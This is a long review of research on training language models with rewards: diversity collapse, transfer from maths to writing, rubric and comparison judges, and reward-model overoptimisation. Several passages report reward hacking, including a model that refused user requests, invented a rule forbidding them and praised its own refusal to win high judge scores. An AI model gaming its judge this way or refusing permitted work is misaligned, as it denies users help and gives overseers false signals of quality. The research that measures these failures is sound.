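A falling pass@k doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out. If training samples eight answers to a problem and one is right, the model's success rate on that problem is probably near 1/8. Its pass@256 is then effectively 1, because (7/8)^256 is about 10^−15. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower its chances on other problems. Most of the effort in standard training goes to problems like this.

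Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two other tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

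Their most interesting experiment trained the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. With no right answers to copy, the model could only be pushed away from its mistakes. Yet its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed comes at least partly from the choice of problems, which developers can change.

This is still modest evidence for new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so "unsolvable" here means rarely solved. Pushing a model away from its usual mistakes may only have made its rare right answers more common.

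### Problems the base model never solves

Other researchers have built tasks that base models fail no matter how many times they try. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) presents DELTA, a set of invented families of programming problems. On the hardest families, the model learned nothing from a pass/fail reward because it never passed. When the reward first gave credit for partial progress and later only for fully correct programs, the model learned procedures it had shown no sign of having.

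Easier problems can play the same role. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model had to find its way through branching paths and could not solve the hardest version of the task. When the researchers added easier versions to the training, the model learned to solve every version. They suggest that it learned useful moves, such as following a branch to its end and then backtracking, and could search among those moves instead of among single tokens.

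Making familiar steps more reliable can produce results that are new in practice. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps in a row, and the model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never have a success to reinforce. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the long one about once in eight attempts. The base model could already do every step, and training only made each one more likely, but sampling from the base model would almost never have produced the whole solution. I think this removes much of the apparent contradiction between the two camps.

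Researchers still disagree about whether a reward can teach a model to combine the steps in the first place. In a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a model learned the functions f and g separately, without seeing them combined. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)) and to apply the same kind of combination in new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that teaching the component skills before using reinforcement learning generalised better to unfamiliar problems than starting from worked examples of the combined task.

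*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite on chains of algebra problems. The model could do each part, but reinforcement learning brought no improvement if its earlier training had included no chains. If that training had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. The paper acknowledges the conflict with Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because a model needs to succeed at least occasionally for reinforcement learning to help, and small differences in earlier training determine whether it does.

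These results are encouraging for essays because a model may not need to have written an excellent one before training, only the parts from which one could be made. But each experiment relied on a programmer who could identify easier problems or define partial progress, and nobody has a comparable measure for a half-finished argument.

### Gains from random rewards

Some improvements after training do not depend on rewarding correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model with random rewards. Its score on the MATH-500 test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 with rewards for correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers worked about as well as rewarding at random. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly improved little or not at all with the same training.

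Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a habit of the Qwen model. It often wrote a short program as part of its reasoning, without running it, and was more accurate when it wrote one. Even random rewards made this habit more common. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the limits that GRPO places on each update, which can favour whatever the model already tends to write. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* later proposed that training activates shortcuts to memorised answers. Wen and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's developers haven't said enough about its training data for anyone to know whether it had already seen the older test problems.

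A useful habit could help on new problems, while a memorised answer helps only on the old test. Either way, a higher score after training doesn't show that the reward taught the model anything. This weakens many results in this field, because so many experiments use Qwen models. Yue and colleagues' finding is less exposed than most, since it also held for a Llama model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the more sceptical reading. It reports that training changed which answers a model gave but not how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic.

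### From mathematics to conversation

Training on checkable tasks might improve open-ended work such as essays even if it only sharpens a model's existing habit of careful reasoning. But this spread may be limited. In Intuitor's comparison runs, training on correct maths answers raised the model's score on general instructions only slightly.

The most careful test so far is *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Most comparisons between the two kinds of training change both the prompts and the reward, so nobody can tell which mattered. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts at a time, always with the same algorithm. The prompts were maths problems, questions from many subjects, or ordinary requests to a chat assistant. The reward came either from checking the answer against a key or from a reward model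 trained on human preferences.

| Training | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 43.4% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, answer key | 79.8% | 43.4% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, answer key | 77.6% | 38.9% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 49.0% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 49.0% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

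Training on maths with an answer key clearly helped in conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain was a little under half of that from training on chat requests with the reward model. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, still scored below the one trained on chat requests, at 30.3%. The science score didn't improve after the maths training, and it fell by 4.5 points after the training on many subjects.

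The transfer was probably smaller than it looks, because training started from a pretrained model, and almost any training that teaches such a model to give a complete answer will raise its score in conversation. Training on maths also raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, from 58.5% to 82.9%, but training on chat requests raised it almost as much, to 82.3%. The two sets of prompts are unlikely to have taught the same amount of programming, so both seem to have brought out an ability the model had gained in pretraining but wasn't using. Yin and colleagues did find fewer reasoning errors on MATH500, though, so the change wasn't only one of format.

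The order of training mattered too. When the model trained on chat requests first and maths second, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, although its Arena-Hard score held up. Training on checkable tasks can therefore undo some of what a model has learned about open-ended ones.

The scores for conversation come from other language models, which may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its scores were much lower but in the same order, with 21.9% for the model trained on chat requests and 8.9% for the one trained on maths. The chat-trained model also stayed ahead after a correction for length and formatting. These checks rule out some simple errors, but they don't show that human readers would agree, or that any of these small models writes well by an expert's standards.

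### From mathematics to criticism

Training on maths might indirectly improve a model's writing by making it a better critic. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) trained a model to read a failed or successful attempt at a maths problem and extract advice for the next attempt. The reward depended on whether the advice led to a right answer. The trained model's advice also improved second attempts at text-based games and at following precise instructions, so what it had learned was not limited to maths. But a program could check the results of those tasks too, and useful advice on a game is easier to recognise than useful advice on an essay.

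Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, found almost no spread in the other direction they tried, from solving problems to judging solutions. They trained a small Qwen3 model on 30 competition problems, rewarding agreement with its own majority answer, and then asked it to judge whether other models' solutions were right. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.8%. Adding a reward for a certain pattern of confidence brought it to 68.0%, but so did adding a random reward. On biology questions, every version scored within about half a point of the original model. The training was very short and used majority votes instead of true answers, so this is weak evidence that better training would also fail to transfer.

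### Models against experts

Finished commercial systems have done much better on open-ended tasks than these small models. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is strong evidence that a model can surpass experts at a task done entirely in words. The donations are especially strong evidence because they measure what people did rather than how highly they rated the text.

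But the result is weak evidence of transfer from checkable tasks. Commercial models learn from vast amounts of persuasive writing in pretraining, then from human preferences and checkable problems, and comparing the finished model with a person can't separate these influences. A model that can recall relevant facts on nearly any subject would have an advantage in an argument even if it reasoned no better than its opponent, and it gets that broad knowledge from pretraining. To show transfer, someone would have to compare two versions of the same model that differed only in their training on maths and code.

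Research is a harder test because it mixes checkable work, such as writing code that runs, with matters of judgement, such as choosing an experiment worth running. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions ended similarly. We would expect this if training on checkable tasks mainly improved the checkable parts of a job. However, two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly.

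Writing gives the clearest indication of where an improvement came from. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by graduates of creative writing programmes and several leading models, written in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers did not know who had written each passage. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writers when the models worked only from instructions and examples, but they preferred ChatGPT after the researchers fine-tuned it on an author's complete works, for both its fidelity to the style and the quality of its writing.

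The models in the first comparison had already gone through their developers' full training, but their writing still didn't satisfy expert readers. Further training to predict one excellent writer's text, with no checkable reward, reversed the result. The task was to imitate that author, whose work set the standard, so a passage could beat the hired writers' passages without being better than anything in the author's books.

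## Ways to build a reward for open-ended text

A model that imitates an author can be judged against that author's complete works, but most requests for text come without such an example. Researchers have tried several other ways to score the quality of stories, medical answers and research reports. Whether training can make a model write better than people have depends largely on how its text is scored.

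### Marking answers against a list

A rubric is a list of criteria with weights, like the marking scheme for an exam. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight:

r(x,y) = Σ wⱼ·cⱼ(x,y) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for saying which symptoms need urgent care, 3 for asking the child's age and 2 for plain language. An answer that lists the urgent symptoms in plain language but doesn't ask the child's age scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

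GRPO then compares that answer with others to the same question. If three others score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the group's average is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.23. The answer's advantage is 0.65, so training makes the answer more likely. If the others score 0.8, 0.8 and 1, the same answer has an advantage of −1.15 and becomes less likely. The model again learns nothing from equal scores, so a useful rubric has to give different scores to the answers the model currently writes.

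Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that an answer key is a rubric with one criterion. At Scale AI, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, GPT-4o read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, usually with seven or eight criteria. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the Qwen model's answers. It either marked each criterion separately, as in the formula, or read the whole rubric and gave one score out of ten. The single score worked slightly better.

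The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Training with rubrics beat training with plain scores out of ten by up to 31% in relative terms. But GPT-4o-mini had supplied the rewards and also marked the test, so some of that gain may reflect its particular habits as a judge. A smaller comparison, on 1,000 of the conversations, separated the effects of the rubric and the reference answer:

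| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Scoring the model's answers against a reference answer and scoring them against a rubric each added about eight points, and using a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. Fine-tuning on the expert answers gave only 20.4%. So the model did better when training scored its answers on the contents of good answers than when it trained the model to copy them.

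One of the published rubrics shows how closely this reward can follow its source. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, and the rubric makes that dose an essential criterion. With the weights used in training, an answer that does everything else right but recommends another dose scores 0.81. This penalty is useful if 150 is the best choice, but if a better physician would have chosen a different dose, it lowers the score of the better answer.

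A rubric also has a maximum score. Two answers that meet every criterion both score 1, even if one is far more perceptive. A model trained with a rubric could still learn to write better than the people who wrote it, because a rubric can include more criteria than any of them would manage to meet in a single answer. But it can't reward a merit that nobody thought to include.

Developers can't pay experts to write a rubric for every training question, so models write most of them. *RubricBench*, a comparison cited in *ConRub-Med* (2026), found that model-written rubrics were still worse than those by experts. In the table above, the model-written rubrics did slightly better than the human ones, but only when the model had a reference answer. This suggests that much of an expert's contribution may be knowing what a good answer contains. *ConRub-Med* tries to replace some of that knowledge by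 having several models write medical criteria independently and keeping the ones they agree on. This should remove odd criteria that only one model wrote, but also good ones that the other models missed.

Judges can also mark answers incorrectly. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give high marks for a criterion even when the answer contains none of the required information. Explicit checks for that information, together with rubrics that adapt during training, improved results on medical tasks.

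Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise bad reasoning even when the final answer is right. It also reports that training with answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than training with either alone.

### Research reports and rubrics that change

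A rubric for a long research report has to cover facts that the rubric's author may not know. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) therefore had a model search the web for each question and write the first criteria from what it found. During training, the same model compared several of the current reports on a question and added new criteria. Some rewarded strengths that the earlier criteria had missed, and others penalised bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score. The software dropped any criterion on which all the reports scored the same and kept the ones whose scores varied most.

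The system started from Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. With search tools but no further training, it averaged 31.9 on four tests of long answers and reports. Fine-tuning on 16,000 examples, mostly of GPT-5 doing research, raised the average to 53.9, and reinforcement learning with the changing rubrics raised it to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial product, averaged 64.9, though its scores on two of the tests came from samples of 100 questions.

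Changing the rubrics during training accounted for at most two points. The initial search seems to have mattered at least as much. In a shorter experiment, the average started at 54.7 and reached 54.8 with a single general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with criteria written from a model's memory, and 56.7 with criteria based on a search.

The gains didn't require a much stronger judge. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the average score was 59.6 when OpenAI's models wrote the rubrics and marked the reports, and 58.3 when the original Qwen3-8B did both. The second setup resembles a model judging its own text, except that the rubric writer had search results and could compare several reports, which gave it information the model lacked when it wrote any one of them.

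The reinforcement learning used only questions that call for long answers, but accuracy on short factual questions also rose, from 58.0% to 61.3%. So some of the skill carried over from open-ended to checkable work, while researchers usually look for transfer in the other direction.

However, all four tests of long answers also use rubrics, so, like the training, they favour answers that cover points someone could list. Shao and colleagues also worked with medical experts on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. DR Tulu was competitive with large commercial systems at supporting its claims, but systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the facts the experts wanted.

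A rubric that changes can in principle partly overcome the limit of a fixed one. If a report makes a good point that nobody had asked for, the rubric writer can add a criterion that rewards it from then on. But the writer has to recognise the point as good, and might instead add a criterion against an original idea that looks like an error.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats writing the rubric as a research project. A model searches over several rounds for relevant facts, constraints and common mistakes, then turns them into small criteria that a judge can check one at a time. The model being trained can do this research itself. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adds separate rewards for format, citation quality and use of search, but gives the rubric the most weight because those features don't show whether a report's content is worthwhile.

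### Judges that explain and compare

A judge can also write its own criteria for each question. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model with 27 billion parameters that writes principles for the question, criticises the answers against them, and then scores the answers. It can repeat this several times and combine the scores by voting. In comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters, sampling more judgements improved accuracy more than using a larger model did.

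Voting, like averaging over writers, reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a judge always scores confident prose one point too high, the average of 16 of its scores is also one point too high.

Scores out of ten are also awkward for creative writing. A judge may give nearly every competent story an eight, so the scores barely distinguish better stories from worse ones. Asking which of two stories is better forces the judge to choose. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2 model partly in this way. The model compared its own answers using rubrics, some written by people. Developers kept updating its judging with results from tasks that have checkable answers, hoping this would also improve its judgement of essays and stories. Gwak and Ritter's small experiment found almost no similar transfer, but it was far too short to rule this out.

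*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test on fiction. It first measures the generation-verification gap for stories. A Qwen3 model wrote several stories for one prompt, compared every pair, and kept the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model. Previous measurements of the gap needed an answer key. Here GPT-5.2 judged quality, so the result shows that a small model can pick stories that a much stronger model prefers.

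The same comparisons then served as a reward. The model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares all 28 pairs on one criterion, such as plot. A story that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7. Every 100 steps, training adds a new criterion, which receives half of the weight while the older ones share the other half. Training adds criteria because a model trained on only one kept improving on it after its stories had begun to get worse overall.

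Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of answers without knowing the order in which the models appeared, and preferred the trained four-billion-parameter model to the original 70.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than another model's verdict, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. Two automatic tests show how much each part of the method contributed:

| Training method | Wins against the original model on stories (judged by GPT-5.2) | Gain on HealthBench |
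|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Growing rubric, separate scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing rubric, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

For stories, most of the improvement came from comparing them with each other instead of scoring each one separately. Each evaluation used only 40 pairs of stories, so the difference between 69.6% and 73.9% could easily be chance. For medical answers, most of the improvement came from adding the criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score a single answer fairly reliably on whether it lists a treatment's side effects, but can't do the same for a single story on whether its plot is clear.

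The medical result also seems to conflict with the finding that general rubrics work badly. Rubrics written for each question produced a 13.5% gain, and 13 general criteria did slightly better. But those 13 were built from HealthBench's own marking criteria, so the training was unusually close to the test.

Comparing all the pairs takes much more computation as the group grows. Writing-Zero, a 2025 method for creative writing, draws one answer from the group and compares each of the others with it, so a group of eight needs seven comparisons instead of 28.

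Comparisons have no top score, so no author's text sets the maximum. Each one has a winner and a loser, so the average reward in every group is one half however good the stories become. The judge's ability to tell which of two good stories is better limits the method, and in this experiment the judge was a small model that never improved. After training, the four-billion-parameter model won 40.0% of comparisons with an untrained model twice its size, up from 12.1%, and 27.9% with one of 14 billion parameters, up from 1.8%. Training made up for much of the difference in size, but the larger models still wrote better without it. The experiment didn't include human writers.

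### Existing text as the answer

Another way to avoid asking for an opinion is to see whether the model's reasoning helps it predict a good answer that already exists. VeriFree and RLPR, two methods from 2025, do this for questions with a reference answer. If the model writes reasoning z in response to question x, and y* is the reference answer, the basic reward is

r(z) = π(y*|x,z)

Suppose the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.6 after one line of reasoning and 0.1 after another. Training then favours the first line of reasoning. The model never has to produce a final answer to be marked, so no judge has to decide whether a differently worded answer means the same as the reference.

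The plain probability of a long reference is too small to be useful. If a reference has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.8, the whole text has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. RLPR therefore averages the token probabilities, which gives 0.8 in this case. To measure how much the reasoning helped, it then subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning.

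The reasoning can go beyond anything in the reference, as Kepler's laws went beyond Brahe's tables. But the reward is highest when the model assigns the reference answer a probability of 1, so reasoning that leads to a better answer would get a lower reward. The problem is worse for essays, because another excellent essay on the same subject may share almost none of the reference's wording.

Reinforcement Pre-Training, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2025, builds a reward from ordinary text. The model reads the beginning of a passage, reasons about it, and predicts what comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the real text and 0 otherwise. Because the text supplies the correct answer, any passage on the web can be used for training without collecting separate questions and references.

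This reward makes the model favour the most common continuation, even when it is a misconception, just as a low sampling temperature does. In the earlier 70/30 split, a model that always predicts A is right 70% of the time, while one that matches the writers' frequencies is right 58% of the time.

But when the next words depend on the result of a calculation or experiment, the reward favours reasoning that gets the result right, whether or not the writer could have predicted it. This is Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text can be harder than writing it, except that the model also gets time to think. The method takes a lot of compute. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each prediction produces about a thousand times as much text as it learns from, so developers have to choose which tokens are worth reasoning about.

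### Another model's surprise

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, need neither a judge's opinion nor a reference. They give the answer to a second model from a different family and measure how surprising it finds each token. If φ is the second model, the reward for token yₜ is

rₜ = log φ(yₜ | the prompt and the answer so far)

In their example, a thoughtful answer has an average surprise of 0.6 and an empty one has 3.4.

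For whole answers, the earlier formula for training with a reward and a KL penalty shows roughly what this does:

π'(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · φ(y|x)^(1/β)

The result multiplies the two models' probabilities, so an answer does well if both models give it a high probability. Suppose the first model gives a good answer 30% and a bad one 70%, while the second gives them 80% and 20%. With β = 1, the good answer rises to 63%. If the second model shares the first one's mistake and also gives them 30% and 70%, the good answer falls to 16%.

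Gorbett and Shirazi trained small models from four families, mostly with a Gemma model as the second opinion. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, two model judges preferred the trained versions to the original models in between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons. One trained model did somewhat worse than a version trained with DPO, which uses preference pairs, but it needed no preference data. It won 44.0% of comparisons with the DPO version, though the paper describes the result as matching DPO.

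In a control experiment with a small Qwen model, the trained version won 55.8% of the time when the second model had random weights, 63.0% when the Qwen model provided its own score, and 70.0% with the best outside model. An outside model therefore helped, but well over half of the improvement didn't depend on it.

Rewarding text for being predictable to a second model seems the least promising approach for writing that surpasses its sources. The reward falls when a true statement, or a fresh way of putting something familiar, has a low probability under the second model. This method can bring a weak model closer to a stronger one, but the highest reward goes to text the stronger model already predicts well.

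### What users write next

Chat assistant users often reveal whether an answer worked by complaining that it ignored an instruction, asking for a shorter version, or reporting that the code failed. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) turns these messages into a reward without anyone labeling them.

They let the model see the user's next message and check how that changes its view of its previous answer. If o is that message, the advantage of token yᵢ is

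Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers yes and then adds that water is wet, so the user repeats the instruction. Suppose the word "water" had a probability of 0.5 before the user repeated it and 0.05 after. Its advantage is −2.3, so training makes it less likely. The "yes" might rise from 0.8 to 0.9, for an advantage of 0.12. The feedback therefore penalizes the words that caused the problem instead of applying equally to the whole answer.

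This works only if the model treats the message as guidance. A model that only predicted documents would assign a higher probability to a wordy answer when given a later complaint about wordiness. So the prompt explains that this is a future message from the user and instructs the model to use it to guide its answer.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which provided about 50,000 follow-up messages. The improvements over the starting models were mostly small. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a creative writing test from 13.7% to 16.2%. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval 2, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard prompts, mainly about maths and coding. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in these conversations, so the models were learning from reactions to other models' mistakes, and they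 might learn more from reactions to their own.

A user's reaction, unlike a reference or a fixed rubric, doesn't depend on what somebody expected a good answer to contain. A user who runs the code and reports an error supplies the kind of grounded reward that Silver and Sutton want. But users send most messages before they have acted on the answer, so the messages show more about whether they liked it than whether it helped. Someone who receives pleasant but bad medical advice may well say thank you. Users who leave give no feedback, and the researchers had to discard about 6,000 conversations that had no follow-up.

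User reactions can reveal a fault that no author foresaw, but this method also relies on the model's existing ability to repair it. If a reader writes that an argument fails and the model can't identify the flaw, the message will do little to improve the model's probabilities.

### Research proposals and real experiments

A developer can judge some open-ended text by acting on it and seeing what happens. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to propose changes to how other language models learn, such as a different architecture or training method. A proposal's true value is how much it lowers the resulting model's loss on unseen text, whether or not any researcher would have found the proposal sensible.

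Testing every proposal would be too expensive. The researchers estimated that a typical reinforcement learning run would need 25,600 proposals, and that testing them at 45 hours each on a modern graphics processor would take about 1.15 million hours and cost more than $16 million. They instead had a frozen language model predict each proposal's effect, using the results of 100 real experiments as examples. From time to time, they tested some of the proposals it rated highest and added the measured results to its examples. Without these added results, the model's rankings eventually became worse than random.

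The trained model, based on Qwen3.8-27B, then made proposals for tasks it hadn't trained on, and the researchers tested the proposals with real training runs. For models that predict text from left to right, its proposals lowered the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text. Proposals from GPT-6-sol, a frontier model, lowered it by an average of 0.007, and those from the untrained Qwen model raised it by 0.008. But when GPT-6-sol could read the results of 300 experiments, the trained model beat it in only 51.7% of comparisons, and 39% of the trained model's proposals raised the loss.

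This reward gives a model the most room to surpass its human sources, because a real experiment can support an idea that every expert would have rejected. It works because a few days of computing are enough to test a proposal and a single number measures the result. Testing a proposal to reform a school system might take ten years, and until the results arrived, nothing would correct the predictions used as rewards.

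## What happens when a judge of text is optimised against

Lin and colleagues kept their predicted rewards useful by repeatedly testing some of the predictions in real experiments. Most rewards for open-ended text have no comparable test. The longer a model trains on such a reward, the less its answers resemble those the judge was trained on.

In an August 2024 post called *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy imagined training AlphaGo with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People would compare pairs of board positions and pick the one they liked better, a reward model would learn from perhaps 100,000 of these choices, and the program would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. He argued that this would fail, partly because people's impressions of a position are a poor substitute for winning. He thought a much worse problem was that the reward model,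 a network with billions of parameters, would by chance give very high scores to some positions unlike any that people had judged, and the program would quickly learn to reach them.

He said the same happens with language models, which may begin to answer many prompts by repeating one word because the reward model scores such answers highly. Developers therefore stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. He still considered RLHF useful, since people can pick the best of several poems that they couldn't have written.

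A judge can pass an ordinary test and still have this weakness. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores one point above everything else. A test on 1,000 typical answers would miss the nonsense 90% of the time. But by the formula for training with a reward and a KL penalty, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of that nonsense by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The nonsense would then make up 69% of the trained model's answers.

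### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a reward model can be trusted. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised answers against a small model and tracked how the gold model scored them.

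The simplest way to optimise is to write n answers and keep the one the small judge likes best. The KL divergence from the original model is then log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score, counted from the original model's average, follows

gold = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the small judge's errors pull it back down. (This β is not the price of departing from the original model in the earlier formula.) With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these values:

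| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Quality peaks when the small judge picks the best of about 148 answers. When it picks from 24 million, all of the improvement is gone, even though the judge's score for the answer it picks never falls as more answers are added. With a worse judge, whose β is 0.5, the peak comes at about six answers and is half as high. Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested it as a prediction and found that it held up to 60,000.

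Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d. Larger judges and more comparisons led to better results. A policy five times as large peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the stronger policy didn't exploit the judge any sooner.

Simple random errors in the judge can't explain the fall in quality. If its score is true quality plus normally distributed noise of the same variance, choosing higher-scoring answers raises average quality by half as much as the score, however high the score goes. For quality to fall, some answers must score well for reasons that have little to do with quality, and strong optimisation must favour them.

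The study used models from the GPT-3 period, so its numbers don't apply to current ones. Its gold judge was also a model, so it measured how a small judge diverges from a large one rather than from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove the pattern.

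*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the exercise with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and smaller judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. If M is the number of comparisons the small judge learned from and K is the KL divergence that training allows, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once the number of comparisons limits the gain, letting the model move further adds nothing. More comparisons raise that limit, but slowly. Going from a thousand to a million raises it by only 41%.

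### Judges that reason and judges with rubrics

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They used its scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then used those judges to train three other models.

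When the judges didn't reason, the trained models got nearly perfect scores from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it.

When the researchers trained models against judges that had learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning, the gold judge's scores kept rising, and rose faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read 100 answers from one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. The gold judge still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this trick.

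The same model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, as judged by GPT-4.1, and ranked above several much larger models. So a high score from a strong judge that wasn't used in training is poor evidence of good writing unless someone has also read the text.

Testing the judges before training did not predict which ones would fail. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8, or 89.7 with rubrics, and the smaller of the two main reasoning judges scored 85.9. Yet the models whose scores from the gold judge fell were the ones trained against the judges with higher agreement.

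Rubrics can fail because the judge misapplies them or because they leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,800 science prompts. A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the results.

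With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the model increasingly got credit for criteria it hadn't met. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at the start and 65% later. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, or that mentioned the right topic without making the right claim.

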